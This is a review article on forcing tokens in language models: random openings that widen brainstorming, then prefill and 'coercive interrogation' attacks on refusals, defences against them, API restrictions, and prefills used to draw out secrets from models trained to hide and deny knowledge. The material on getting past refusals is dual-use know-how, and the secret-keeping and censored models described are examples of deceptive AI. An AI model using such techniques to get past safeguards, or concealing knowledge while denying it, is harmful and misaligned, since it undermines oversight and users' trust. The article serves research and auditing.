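Luo and colleagues ran the prompt "List 5 interesting battlefields in world history" on GPT-5.1 1,000 times with ordinary decoding and 1,000 times with Recoding-Decoding. GPT-4o extracted the names, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with access to web search, then checked them, located them on a map and removed duplicates. Ordinary decoding produced 19 distinct battlefields, all in Europe and America, including Waterloo and Gettysburg. Recoding-Decoding produced 1,307, including all of those 19 and many in Asia, Africa and the Middle East. Gemini rejected 113 of the 5,000 names from Recoding-Decoding, for a relevance score of 0.98, and none from ordinary decoding, for a score of 1.00.

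The baseline was weak because every ordinary run started a new conversation. A user who kept asking for five more battlefields in one conversation would have 20 after four lists without repeats, one more than ordinary decoding found in 1,000 runs. Luo and colleagues did not test this for battlefields.

A broader test covered 50 brainstorming topics, from museum exhibitions to video game concepts, on four models. Each method ran 50 times per topic, with room for about five ideas per run. The researchers counted distinct ideas by grouping those with similar embeddings into clusters. Recoding-Decoding produced more clusters than ordinary decoding on every model, and the difference was larger on the newer models.

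A longer test on GPT-5.1 used 1,000 runs per topic. For topics with a very large range of answers, such as advertising campaigns, Recoding-Decoding was still producing new clusters at an almost constant rate at the end. Growth slowed for fashion accessories, a topic with fewer valid answers. Recoding-Decoding produced nearly all the clusters that ordinary decoding did, while ordinary decoding produced only 30 to 40 percent of the clusters from Recoding-Decoding.

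The third large test used 500 prompts from five public collections, including NoveltyBench, essay topics from a graduate admissions exam and questions from a history forum. A model scored diversity from 0 to 1 by judging how much pairs of replies differed. Across three models, the average score was 0.68 with Recoding-Decoding and 0.33 without it, while relevance was 0.98 with it and 0.99 without. The gains in diversity varied greatly by task. On Gemini 3, diversity rose from 0.37 to 0.99 for requests to expand the description of an image, but only from 0.52 to 0.55 for creative writing prompts.

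### Each part alone, and temperature

Luo and colleagues also tested the noun and the stem separately on GPT-5.1. Either one alone produced far more clusters than ordinary decoding and only slightly fewer than both together. Relevance was 0.996 with the noun alone, 0.998 with the stem alone and 0.991 with both. The noun-only version is an ordinary prompt with a random word in it, so most of the gain on this model is available without forcing.

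The comparison with temperature used GPT-3.5, and all outputs went through the same grammar correction. Raising the temperature from 1.4 to 1.6 increased the average number of clusters per topic from 201 to 236 but lowered relevance from 99.2 to 92.0 percent. At 1.7 and above, the number of clusters fell, as the text became too garbled to repair. Recoding-Decoding reached 333 clusters at 98.7 percent relevance.

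Part of that lead may come from longer lists. If each topic had 50 runs, as in the main test, lists of five could yield at most 250 clusters, so reaching 333 would require many replies with more than five ideas. One GPT-3.5 example in the supplement has 13. Longer lists would not explain the difference in relevance.

Luo and colleagues then used another model, Qwen2.5-32B, to compute the probability of the first 15 tokens of each output. Recoding-Decoding outputs were less probable than ordinary ones, but their probabilities stayed within a fairly narrow range. High temperatures produced a much wider range that included extremely improbable text, as one would expect if a high temperature disturbs sampling at every position. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) trace lost diversity to how a model divides probability between valid and invalid continuations at each step. A high temperature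 makes unlikely continuations more probable, whether they are valid or invalid.

### "Generate 5 more ideas"

The result that fits least well with the case for forcing is in the supplement. On GPT-3.5, Luo and colleagues included a continuation prompt among the baselines. The first run used the original prompt, and each of the next 49 kept the entire conversation and added "Generate 5 more ideas". For every method and topic, GPT-4o compared 20 random pairs of replies and rated each pair as almost identical (0), partially similar (1) or mostly different (2). The averages, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, were:

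| Method on GPT-3.5 | Pairwise diversity | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Same prompt, fresh runs | 0.64 | 99.7% |
| "Think outside the box" added | 0.67 | 99.5% |
| Temperature of 1.6 | 0.81 | 92.0% |
| 50 different phrases asking for variety | 0.81 | 86.5% |
| "Generate 5 more ideas", history kept | 0.91 | 98.1% |
| Recoding-Decoding | 0.94 | 99.7% |

By this measure, the continuation prompt closed almost nine tenths of the gap between fresh runs and Recoding-Decoding. This was on one of the models that allow true completion, where the stem really is a forced token. A separate study, *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses* (Troshin and Fokkens, 2025), also found that asking for several answers at once, or one by one with the earlier ones in view, gave more diversity than independent samples at comparable quality.

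But pairwise diversity can miss a large difference in coverage. Suppose one method produces 50 replies, made up of ten different replies five times each. Two replies drawn at random differ with probability 45/49, so the method scores 0.92. Another method produces one reply 25 times and 25 others once each. It scores only 0.76, although it produces 26 different replies and the first method produces ten.

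The pairwise score also barely changes when a method runs out of new answers. If the first method keeps cycling through its ten replies until it has produced 1,000, the score only drops from 0.92 to 0.90, while a cumulative count of distinct replies would stay at ten. A conversation that avoids its recent answers but returns to older ones could therefore get a high pairwise score despite poor coverage.

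Luo and colleagues argue that this is what happens, and that other methods start to repeat themselves long before a user has seen enough. They have limited evidence on conversations that keep their history. They plot cumulative counts over 50 runs for one topic, 18th-century world history, and report that Recoding-Decoding ended with a higher count than every ordinary method on every model. Their 1,000-run tests compare it only with fresh runs. Those tests show that Recoding-Decoding keeps finding new ideas after fresh runs have mostly stopped, but not whether its lead over a continuing conversation grows. Meincke and colleagues studied a long GPT-4 conversation, and their results suggest that one conversation can keep producing new ideas for quite a while, though they were lenient in counting ideas as new.

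### How the scores count relevance and difference

Inserting random words could easily produce nonsense, so the relevance scores are important. Outside the battlefield test, GPT-4o assigned them by rating each reply as relevant, partially relevant or irrelevant. Luo and colleagues gave full credit for the first two ratings because, they argue, model judges undervalue unfamiliar answers. For example, GPT-4o rated medieval Church funeral practices as relevant to a request for a world history topic but Tibetan sky burials as only partially relevant.

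They checked the judge, GPT-4o, against three human raters on 500 replies. Of the 108 replies that GPT-4o had called partially relevant, a majority of the raters considered 77 percent fully relevant, which supports the decision to merge the two ratings. After merging, the human majority agreed with GPT-4o 97 percent of the time, but this is weak evidence of how well it catches bad answers. GPT-4o had called only 11 of the 500 replies irrelevant, so a rater who approved every reply would have agreed with it 98 percent of the time.

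Relevance is also a low standard. All the Halloween party themes from Recoding-Decoding counted as relevant, including "bubbling cheese soup". Luo and colleagues left out quality scores on purpose, because the models that assign them give higher scores to mainstream ideas. One such model gave "The Enlightenment in Europe" ten out of ten as a history topic and Tibetan sky burial two. Their objection is reasonable, but without quality scores there is no measure of how many of the extra ideas a user would want.

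The method has no step for correcting facts. Luo and colleagues left one out because a model asked to fix errors tends to turn unusual answers back into conventional ones. The omission matters little for party themes but a great deal for history topics, where a forced opening can produce a fluent sentence about something that never happened. The battlefield test included a factual check, but the larger tests did not.

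The counts of distinct ideas depend on how similar two ideas must be to share a cluster. Luo and colleagues used the same similarity threshold for every method, but picked one that separated the methods well. They report consistent results across ten clustering algorithms, so the ranking is more trustworthy than any particular count. The pairwise judge used a broader definition of difference, since its instructions also included writing style and tone. The abstract on Luo and colleagues' current project page gives the overall gain in diversity and creativity as two to three times, far below the nearly seventyfold difference in battlefields.

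### Randomness in the prompt

In *Addressing LLM Diversity by Infusing Random Concepts*, Agrawal and Goyal (2026) put unrelated words or sentences before requests such as "Name 10 Hollywood actors". They asked four models 100 such questions, 100 times each. Adding one random word raised the median number of different items from 18 to 35 for the small Gemma 3 4B, but only from 16 to 18 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The gains were statistically significant for all four models. Ten random words did no better than one.

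Agrawal and Goyal also tried meaningless strings of letters on Gemma and report that these worked too. The results for strings match those for words to every digit, so one of the tables may contain an error. Their words differ from the noun in Recoding-Decoding mainly in having no stated connection with the request. "Related to SKY" tells the model to use the word, while a loose "giggle" before a question about languages is easy to ignore. This may explain why their gains were much smaller, but the two experiments used different models and tasks, so the explanation is untested.

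A model can also write a random string and use it to choose an answer, as in *String Seed of Thought* (Misaki and Akiba, 2025). When the task was to pick from a fixed set of options, models often added up the characters' numerical codes, divided by the number of options and took the remainder. Suppose the options are the five rainy-afternoon openings, numbered from 0 to 4, and the string is "k7Q". The codes are 107, 55 and 81, which add up to 243. Dividing by 5 leaves 3, so the choice is "Build", an opening with a natural probability of 0.009.

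The string doesn't need to be perfectly random. Misaki and Akiba prove a bound for this procedure, which for equally biased, independent characters and a prime number of options is

distance from a uniform choice ≤ (√(M − 1) / 2) × (2d)^n + sampling error

Here M is the number of options, n is the length of the string, and d measures how far the distribution of each character's remainder is from uniform (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability). With five options and a d of 0.25, ten characters bring the first term below 0.001. Characters in a model's string usually depend on each other, and a second theorem covers that case for a more complex way of processing the string.

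When a request is open-ended, the model has to create its own options. It usually listed candidates and used the string to pick one, but for creative tasks it more often wrote a template and filled in each element at random. On one part of NoveltyBench, DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, averaged 6.19 different answers out of eight with this method, compared with 4.70 when asked for a diverse answer and 5.57 at a higher temperature.

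### Randomness in the plan

Zhang, Xin and Zhong (2026), in *Where You Inject Diversity Matters*, got the opposite result with String Seed of Thought on other models. On GPT-5-mini, 20 replies to a NoveltyBench prompt contained 4.74 different answers with the method and 15.25 without it. To find out why, they measured how much of the variety in a random source reaches the output, using what they call a transmission score:

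T = I(Y; Z | X) / H(Z | X)

X is the prompt, Z the random source and Y the output. H is entropy, a measure of how varied the source is, and I is the part of the output's variety that comes from the source. A score of 0 means the source has no effect, and 1 means the source can be identified exactly from the output. On Qwen3-4B, random strings scored 0.003 on one set of prompts and 0.006 on another.

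Misaki and Akiba had warned that models with fewer than about eight billion parameters may be unable to do the arithmetic, which may explain the Qwen result. It is less clear why the method failed on GPT-5-mini. A string is unrelated to the subject, so it can help only if the model turns it into a choice.

Zhang, Xin and Zhong therefore plan the variety before the model writes any replies. In their outline method, the model writes a batch of short, deliberately different outlines, each with four to six keywords for tone, format, perspective and focus, and then writes one reply from each. In their keyword method, the model lists ways the replies could differ and possible values for each, such as a satirical or an earnest tone. Software then picks combinations of values that have as little in common as possible. The transmission scores were between 0.46 and 0.55. On Qwen3-4B, a model judge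 rated the diversity of NoveltyBench replies at about 5.0 out of 10 with either method, up from 2.4 for plain repetition, and the quality ratings rose slightly.

They also tested the cause directly by making the keyword combinations share more and more values, and the diversity of the replies fell in proportion. Each outline narrowed what the model wrote, and the variety came from changing the outline between replies. Forced openings work in a similar way, except that they fix only a few letters instead of describing the content.

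*Gacha Decoding* (2026) also separates planning from random choice. The model lists the decisions that will shape its reply and the possible values for each, and an external random number generator chooses among them. The drawback is that a type of answer the model never lists cannot come up, whereas a random stem such as "Tib" can lead to an unlisted topic.

### When forcing is unnecessary

An ordinary prompt is usually enough to get a handful of different ideas. Luo and colleagues ran 100 NoveltyBench prompts five times each and counted how often all five results were different. All five differed for 95 percent of prompts with Recoding-Decoding and 85 percent with Verbalized Sampling, which uses only an ordinary prompt. The figure was 82 percent for human answers and 15 percent for ordinary repetition.

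Judging by the GPT-3.5 result, the same is true of a few dozen lists in one conversation. It is also true of questions with few possible answers. If the user can say how the answers should differ, outlines or keywords are easier to control than random stems and don't leave broken words to repair.

Developers can also train a model to vary its answers. *PRISM* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) added random noise to the numerical representation of certain special tokens in the prompt and trained models on several good answers to each prompt. On story prompts, this raised a small Qwen model's diversity score from 30.2 to 41.4 and its quality score from 36.1 to 51.0. Adding the same noise to a model with ordinary training increased diversity slightly but lowered quality. *CreativeInstruct* (2026) trains models to insert, on their own, tokens that trigger more creative text. Both approaches require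 access to the model's weights.

Random openings are more practical than a conversation for very long searches because each run is independent, so thousands can run at once. In a conversation, the turns must run in order, and the model has to process all the earlier answers again at each turn. Random openings also make two people who ask the same question less likely to get the same ideas.

Forcing a chosen word also gives finer control over how often a subject comes up. Luo and colleagues asked for facts about 18th-century world history and inserted "China" at the start of a sentence with a set probability, from 5 to 80 percent. The number of sentences about Chinese history rose in proportion. An instruction to include "a minimal focus on China" produced more such sentences than inserting the word 15 percent of the time.

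## Forcing as a test of refusals

The term "coercive interrogation" began as a metaphor in *Make Them Spill the Beans! Coercive Knowledge Extraction from (Production) LLMs* (2023), by Zhang, Shen and colleagues at Purdue University. They compared existing attacks on refusals, which rely on carefully worded prompts, to delicate questioning. They compared their own method to coercive interrogation because it leaves the prompt unchanged and forces some of the reply's tokens. The 2023 version required access to the model's logits. The version published in 2024, *On Large Language Models' Resilience to Coercive Interrogation*, needs only a ranked list of the top candidate tokens at each position.

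The method relies on two observations. A model that refuses a question may still answer it if forced to use a lower-ranked token, and a model that has begun to answer tends to continue. In the Purdue tests, models continued for 74 to 90 tokens on average after an intervention before needing another. The first intervention usually came at the first token of the reply, while later ones came at no particular position. The tendency to continue has limits, since forcing only at the start cut the success rate by about half.

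### Ten models and fifty questions

Zhang and colleagues interrogated ten models from 2023 with 50 questions from a competition on testing refusals. They counted an attempt as successful if they judged the answer harmful, relevant, complete and clear.

| Model | Success on the first attempt | Success within five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Five general-purpose open-weight models (average) | 92% | 98% |
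| Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 76% each | 76% each |
| OpenAI's text-davinci-003 | 46% | 46% |
| Code Llama 13B Instruct | 56% | 86% |
| Code Llama 13B Python | 2% | 4% |

On each new attempt, the software excluded the continuations it had chosen before, so the five answers had to differ. Forcing a different opening in every reply widens a set of ideas in the same way. Across 250 pairs of model and question for the five general-purpose models, first attempts succeeded in 230 and the extra attempts in 15 more. The extra attempts added nothing for OpenAI's models, whose interface showed only five candidates per position and so left few alternatives. Zhang and colleagues also interrogated models with 50 ordinary questions and collected ten answers to each. All were reasonable and harmless, and they differed in qualities such as conciseness.

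Two automatic classifiers rated the general-purpose models' answers to every question as harmful. The design partly guaranteed this result, because during an interrogation the software kept only the text that the tested model itself judged to answer the question. The answers had therefore already passed a filter for much the same property that the classifiers looked for. On the first attempt, 20 answers passed both classifiers but failed the human check, so the human figures are more informative. They also have a weakness, since Zhang and colleagues did the judging themselves. The team could not easily get ethics approval to show such text to outside raters, so at least two members read each answer, which took over 160 hours in total.

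The abstract contrasts the 92 percent with 62 percent for prompt-based attacks, but the 62 percent comes from a single model, Llama 2 70B. On that model, interrogation succeeded on the first attempt for 94 percent of the questions, while two prompt-based attacks succeeded for 62 and 50 percent. The gap was much smaller within five attempts, when interrogation reached 100 percent and both prompt-based attacks reached 92 percent.

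Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers use interrogation during training to measure how strongly a model resists. One possible measure is the number of interventions per successful answer, which averaged between 2.4 and 3.0 for the general-purpose models and varied with the topic. However, a failed interrogation doesn't always mean a strong refusal. Text-davinci-003 needed about 14 interventions per answer, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that its lower success rate reflects limited knowledge. Code Llama Python mostly failed because it repeated itself. Its first-attempt success rate rose from 2 to 60 percent with a setting that discourages repetition.

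### Refusals that depend on the first few tokens

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation for why so few interventions would be enough: refusal training had mainly changed the first few tokens of a reply.

Suppose a developer trains a model not to reveal the ending of a novel. Before the training, the model begins helpfully with probability 0.9 and then reveals the ending with probability 0.8, so the natural probability of a spoiler is 0.72. Training can reduce the first probability to 0.001 and leave the second unchanged. The natural probability of a spoiler then falls to 0.0008, and the model looks safe in ordinary tests. But if someone forces the helpful beginning, the probability of a spoiler is still 0.8. Deeper training would also lower the second probability, for example to 0.04.

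Qi and colleagues looked for this pattern in Llama 2 7B and Google's Gemma 7B, using 330 harmful requests. They compared each chat model with its base model, the version before post-training, by measuring how far apart the two next-token distributions were at each position k of a harmful answer:

D(k) = Σ P_chat(v | x, y_<k) × log [P_chat(v | x, y_<k) / P_base(v | x, y_<k)]

Here x is the request, y_<k is the part of the answer before position k, and the sum runs over all tokens v. This measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the distributions are identical. It was much higher at the first few tokens than later. After the first few tokens of a harmful answer, the chat model's predictions were therefore close to those of a model with no refusal training.

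The reverse experiment supports the same conclusion. The Llama 2 base model gave harmful answers to 69 percent of the requests, but when Qi and colleagues forced it to begin with a refusal phrase, the figure fell to between 2 and 16 percent, depending on the phrase. The base model could already continue a refusal, so post-training could achieve most of its effect by making refusal openings likely.

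Qi and colleagues trace the problem to the training data. People who write example replies don't normally start a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own replies. Once it reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never starts a harmful answer, so it gets almost no practice at stopping one.

Qi and colleagues also tested how much the first tokens matter during fine-tuning. Fine-tuning Llama 2 7B Chat on harmful examples normally raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5 to 88.9 percent. When they added a penalty that kept the probabilities of mainly the first five tokens close to their original values, the rate rose only to 4.6 percent.

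A normal language model generates the first tokens of its reply first. In *Beyond Token Positions*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) separated a token's position from the order of generation by using diffusion language models, which start with a blank reply and fill in positions in any order over many steps. They inserted a compliant phrase before generation began and varied its place in the reply. In LLaDA, harmful answers rose from 1.3 percent without the phrase to 93.9 percent with it at the start and 29.7 percent with it three quarters of the way through. In Dream, they rose from 1.9 percent to 74.1 percent with the phrase at the start and 5.1 percent with it at the later position. A phrase inserted before generation thus influences the rest of the reply even from a late position, but its effect is strongest at the start.

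### Training models to recover

If models are never trained to stop midway through a harmful answer, an obvious remedy is to train them to do so. Qi and colleagues wrote 256 training examples in which a harmful answer breaks off and a refusal follows. In half of the training draws, the refusal came after 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer, and in the other half it came at the start. To preserve the model's usefulness, they also trained it on ordinary requests paired with its own original replies.

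On Llama 2 7B Chat, prefills of 5 to 40 tokens led to harmful answers in 42 to 57 percent of cases before the training and 2.8 to 4.5 percent after it. In a comparison of answer quality with an older OpenAI model, the model's win rate fell slightly, from 51.8 to 49.5 percent. The training helped less against an automated prompt-based attack, whose success rate fell from 36.5 to 18.4 percent. The model also remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful examples.

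*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) organises preference training in stages. Across three models, the staged training suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as standard preference training at positions 20 to 100. According to the paper, this is why the models resisted prefills better.

*Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (2024) trains a model to produce a special reset token when its partial answer is unsafe, then write a new reply from scratch. The unsafe text stays in the model's input, where it can help the model write a safer reply, but the software removes it before the user sees the result.

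*Backtracking for Safety* (2025) points out that a complete restart is wasteful if only one phrase in several pages is at fault. Its method, BSAFE, lets the model return to any earlier point and replace only the unsafe part. But when *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) trained a model on data made with the BSAFE recipe, a judge model rated the trained model's general answers significantly worse than an ordinary assistant model's. The later paper proposes a shorter correction, in which the model outputs the type of violation and how far to go back, without rewriting the faulty passage first.

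### Restoring a refusal during generation

Some newer defences leave the weights unchanged and intervene while the model runs. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) builds on the finding that a model's activations indicate harmful content more clearly when the software inserts the marker that normally opens an assistant's turn. Inserting this marker partway through an answer makes the model reassess what it has written.

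*J-Anchor* (Yang, Zhao and Li, 2026) tracked two signals in models' activations as they read a forced opening: a refusal signal, based on words such as "sorry" and "cannot", and a harm-recognition signal, based on words such as "illegal" and "dangerous". Both weakened as the forced text got longer, but only the refusal signal fell to the level typical of harmless requests. The models appeared to keep recognising the request as harmful after they had stopped refusing.

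J-Anchor uses what remains of that recognition. It measures both signals just before the reply begins, when the forced text can't yet have affected them. If they are high enough, it sets a target for the refusal signal and adds back whatever is missing as the model reads the forced text:

correction = max(0, ρ × max(R₀, H₀) − R)

R₀ and H₀ are the initial refusal and harm signals, R is the current refusal signal, and ρ sets the strength. The formula applies separately to several components of the refusal signal. Once the model starts generating its own tokens, J-Anchor corrects a component only if it drops below its initial level.

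Yang and colleagues tested short prefills on three small models and three sets of harmful requests. The prefills produced harmful answers in 54 to 89 percent of cases without a defence, and in at most 3.8 percent with J-Anchor. They also tried prefills of 500 tokens and compared J-Anchor with two versions of Any-Depth Alignment. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of one set of harmful requests that the model answered after a long prefill, followed by the percentage of harmless requests that it refused without a prefill.

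| Defence | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 4 E4B | Qwen3.5 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4 / 7.6 | 92.3 / 12.0 | 91.7 / 6.0 |
| Any-Depth Alignment, inserted marker | 6.4 / 40.8 | 0.3 / 37.6 | 0.0 / 48.0 |
| Any-Depth Alignment, trained detector | 0.3 / 8.4 | 8.9 / 60.4 | 1.3 / 40.8 |
| J-Anchor | 0.3 / 7.6 | 0.0 / 16.0 | 0.0 / 6.4 |

All three defences stopped most forced answers and differed mainly in how many needless refusals they caused. On a second set of harmless requests, J-Anchor increased refusals by at most 5.3 percentage points, for Qwen3.5. Protection was weaker on a fourth model, Qwen3 8B, where 11.5 percent of long prefills still succeeded.

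The initial check on the two signals matters for ordinary use, because without it Qwen3.5's accuracy on a set of difficult mathematics problems fell from 87 to 43 percent. The evidence that a lost refusal signal explains the attacks is also stronger for some models than for others. Random changes to the activations failed to stop many attacks on Llama and both Qwen models, but on Gemma they stopped attacks almost as well as J-Anchor did, so any sufficiently strong disturbance may be enough to stop a harmful answer in that model.

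These defences are not yet standard. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, tested more than 20 prefill strategies and found that prefills worked consistently against all the major open-weight models of the time. Some large reasoning models resisted generic prefills but not ones tailored to them. Anyone running an open-weight model can also leave out a defence that runs alongside it.

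### Which interfaces still allow forcing

Companies that keep their weights private can protect their models more simply, by removing interface features that allow forcing. According to Anthropic's release notes, Claude Opus 4.6 launched without support for prefills on 5 February 2026. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* states that Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 also return an error when a request contains a prefill. Fable 5 still let developers force the model to call a tool, such as a search function, but Fable 5.1 does not.

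Anthropic's interface for software written for OpenAI's models does not return token probabilities or allow token biasing. *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, Anthropic's documentation, lists the settings for both as "ignored", so a request that includes them gets a normal reply. An auditor who has not read the documentation could mistake that reply for the result of a forced token.

Anthropic has also restricted changes to earlier parts of a conversation. Its newer models return their reasoning in encrypted blocks, which developers send back with the next message. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the interface now checks whether the text before such a block has changed. If it has, the request fails unless the developer has opted to have the reasoning removed. The check applies to all accounts on Fable 5.2 and to newer accounts on several other models. It is meant to hinder distillation,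 the use of one model's output to train another, though Anthropic acknowledges that such edits also have legitimate uses. Anthropic gives this reason for restricting edits to earlier turns, not for removing prefills.

Some other providers allow more: certain OpenAI models support token probabilities and biasing, and DeepSeek's chat model accepts prefills.

### Closed access and outside auditors

The Purdue results give some idea of how much protection closed access offers. When Zhang and colleagues used only the top five candidates on Llama 2 70B, first-attempt success fell from 94 to 8 percent. Adding a short prefill raised it to 66 percent, so restricting the ranked list protects much less if prefills remain available. On the GPT-3.5 models, five candidates were enough for a 76 percent success rate. Removing access to both the ranked list and prefills prevents this attack, but not attacks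 that work through the prompt.

It also prevents outsiders from running the tests described above. Through a closed interface, a refusal that depends on three tokens looks the same as one that would hold throughout a reply. Auditors can still vary their prompts, but they can't start the model partway into an answer to see whether it stops. They also lose a way to recover knowledge that a model doesn't reveal and map the topics it avoids.

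Even with prefills, testing a commercial service would not isolate the effects of the model's own training. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, runs with separate safety classifiers that can decline a request. The behaviour of the whole system matters most for a user's safety, but an auditor who wants to know what the model would do if the classifiers failed has to test the model on its own.

Developers can still run such tests internally, as Zhang and colleagues propose, but outsiders must then rely on the developers' accounts of the results. Developers could preserve some independent testing by giving selected researchers more access than the public has. Anthropic already lets researchers apply to keep using Claude Opus 3, which it retired in January 2026. That model is old enough to accept prefills, but results from it may not apply to current models.

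Auditors can force the tokens of any open-weight model, but so can attackers. Better defences could also make auditing harder, because a model that has learned to break off after a suspicious opening might do the same when an auditor uses a prefill to look for hidden knowledge. Yang and colleagues' main tests don't address this, since they used prefills only with harmful requests.

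## Drawing out knowledge that a model denies having

Auditors also use prefills to look for concealed knowledge, which a model acts on but denies or misstates when asked. One example is a model that gives every user the iron intake recommended for women but says it has no information about the user's gender when asked. A denial like this is harder to notice than a refusal because it can look like an honest answer.

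A model asked a direct question can open with a denial, and training can make that opening almost certain. Starting the reply with a sentence stem, such as "My secret is:", prevents this. A denial would be awkward after the stem, so most of the probability goes to words that name something. If much of the model's other behaviour depends on one fact, that fact may be the most probable completion, and greedy decoding will then output it. However, even a model with no secret will complete the stem, so the completion doesn't prove what a model believes.

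### Three models with known secrets

Researchers can score a method for finding secrets only if they already know the secret. Cywiński and colleagues therefore trained three kinds of model organisms, which are models deliberately given a known secret or flaw.

The secret-word models, built on Google's Gemma 2 9B, play a guessing game. Each gives hints about one word (gold, moon or flag) but never says it. The training data contained 300 conversations with hints and 150 examples of refusing to reveal the word. The word appeared nowhere in the data, so the model had to infer it from the hints.

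The encoded-instruction model, built on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, receives an extra instruction with each question, written in Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The model follows the instruction, for example by answering in the style of a telegram, but doesn't reveal it to the user. Training used about 43,000 examples of following such instructions and 5,000 of keeping them secret.

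The user-gender models, also built on Gemma 2 9B, were trained on 500 questions whose right answer depends on the user's gender. The answers always suited a woman in one version and a man in the other. Another 225 examples trained the models to deny knowing the user's gender and to reply that they have no gender themselves.

Cywiński and colleagues also mixed in ten times as much unrelated chat data. They had omitted this data for the secret-word and user-gender models in an earlier draft, and the training left such clear traces in the secret-word models' activations that tools for reading activations looked unrealistically good.

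They then checked that the models had the knowledge. They asked the secret-word models for a hint about any word, gave the encoded-instruction model 20 instructions it had never seen, and asked the user-gender models 400 two-choice questions, such as which iron intake applied to the user. The trained models did far better than the original models, and about as well as the original models did when the prompt stated the secret.

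The auditor was a smaller model that was told what kind of secret to look for. Gemma 3 4B had one guess at the word or the gender. Llama 3.1 8B, which can't decode Base64, had five guesses at the instruction, and a GPT-4 model scored the closest guess on its similarity to the real instruction.

### What the auditor found

In the harder of two tests, the questions asked for the secret directly, and the models mostly refused. The auditor saw one question, the model's reply and the output of one method. The scores are percentages, and for the encoded instruction they measure similarity.

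| Extra information for the auditor | Secret word | Encoded instruction | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1 | 13.4 | 50.5 |
| Reply to a many-shot prompt | 1.5 | 18.0 | 56.1 |
| Reply at a high temperature | 1.6 | 23.0 | 59.8 |
| Reply with noise in the activations | 1.4 | 16.8 | 57.1 |
| Tokens from the logit lens | 4.1 | 21.4 | 66.2 |
| Tokens most similar to the activations | 2.8 | 52.2 | 57.9 |
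| Feature descriptions from a sparse autoencoder | 1.4 | 26.3 | 87.0 |
| Completion of a prefilled reply | 4.3 | 95.9 | 95.5 |
| Completion of the user's turn | 7.2 | 96.8 | 97.7 |

In user-turn completion, the auditor supplies an exchange in which the assistant declines to answer. The auditor then starts the user's next message with words such as "Yes, it's:" and lets the model finish it. The idea is that training in secrecy mainly affects what the model writes as the assistant. The method did slightly better than an ordinary prefill on all three secrets.

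The many-shot prompt contained about 8,000 tokens of example conversations in which an assistant gives away secrets. Longer prompts might have worked better, but Gemma 2 can't process much more text than that. Examples of an assistant decoding Base64 did help with the encoded instruction, but Cywiński and colleagues left them out of the main test because an auditor would have to know about the encoding already to think of including them.

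The logit lens and the sparse autoencoder are white-box tools, which read the model's activations. The logit lens converts activations from a middle layer into the tokens they would predict, while a sparse autoencoder splits them into features that people can describe. These tools work best when the model is using its secret. In the easier test, where the user asked for a hint, tokens from the logit lens raised the auditor's success at identifying the secret word from 42.1 to 84.0 percent. A model can refuse a direct demand without using the word, which leaves much less to find in its activations.

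The gender result is the most convincing for prefills. The score is an average over the female and male versions, so a stem that always produced "female" would score 50 percent. Scoring above 95 percent requires completions that change with the training. The result for the encoded instruction is less impressive, because the original Llama model could already decode some Base64. It shows that a stem overcomes the trained refusal to decode, but anyone who recognised the format could have decoded the secret with an ordinary tool.

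### Ten stems for each secret

Before the main test, Cywiński and colleagues tried ten stems for each secret on a separate set of questions. For the encoded instruction, eight stems scored 100 percent and two scored 98. For the user's gender, the stems were close paraphrases, but their scores ranged from 44.6 percent for "My analysis shows your gender is" to 88.0 percent for "The gender I've concluded for you is". For the secret word, all ten stems scored 0 percent.

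The 95.5 percent for gender in the main test comes from the best of the ten stems. The average for all ten in the preliminary test was about 59 percent, not much better than a coin toss. Someone auditing a model with an unknown secret has no correct answers to use in picking the best stem. At best, they could pick it using a model organism with a similar secret and hope that it also works on the model they are auditing.

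The failure with the secret word has a different cause. After the stem, the model seldom refused, but it usually completed the sentence with a wrong word, such as "secret". Cywiński and colleagues suspect that training had strongly suppressed the English token for the secret word. In a made-up example, the secret word "gold" would have a probability of 90 percent after the stem, but training lowers its logit by 8. Its weight relative to the other tokens falls by a factor of e⁸, or about 3,000, and its probability drops to 0.3 percent. The stem still prevents a refusal, but another word is now more likely than "gold".

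They tested this by asking for the word in 20 other languages. The model kept refusing when given only the question, but it revealed the word far more often when given both the question and the stem. This fits the explanation, since the Spanish or German word consists of different tokens, which the training had not suppressed. It also shows a limit to what Qi and colleagues found about refusals that depend on the first few tokens, because forcing the opening helps only if training left the probability of the answer itself intact.

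Adding random noise to the activations, which is meant to disrupt whatever the model has learned about hiding its secret, did little to help. In the preliminary test, the best stem's score rose from 0 to 2 percent, with a margin of error of 2.7 points, and another rose to 1 percent. In the main test, noise raised the secret-word score from 4.3 to 4.7 percent and lowered the encoded-instruction score from 95.9 to 92.3 percent. These figures do not support Cywiński and colleagues' description of noise combined with prefills as highly effective for the secret word.

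All these secrets came from a single round of training on example conversations. Secrets that arise by accident during long training may be harder to extract. The models are also simple enough that a person might uncover their secrets just by talking to them for a while.

### Censored models as a more natural test

Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, looked for models that conceal knowledge even though researchers had not trained them to. They chose Chinese developers' open-weight models, which often refuse, deflect or give false answers on politically sensitive subjects. Most of the experiments used Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking.

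The models sometimes answer the same questions correctly, which suggests they have the information. They can also recognise their own false answers. Casademunt and colleagues showed Qwen3-32B its own replies, presented as another model's, and it sorted them into true and false with 86.3 percent accuracy, with both groups weighted equally. GPT-4.1 mini, an uncensored OpenAI model, reached 91.8 percent on the same replies.

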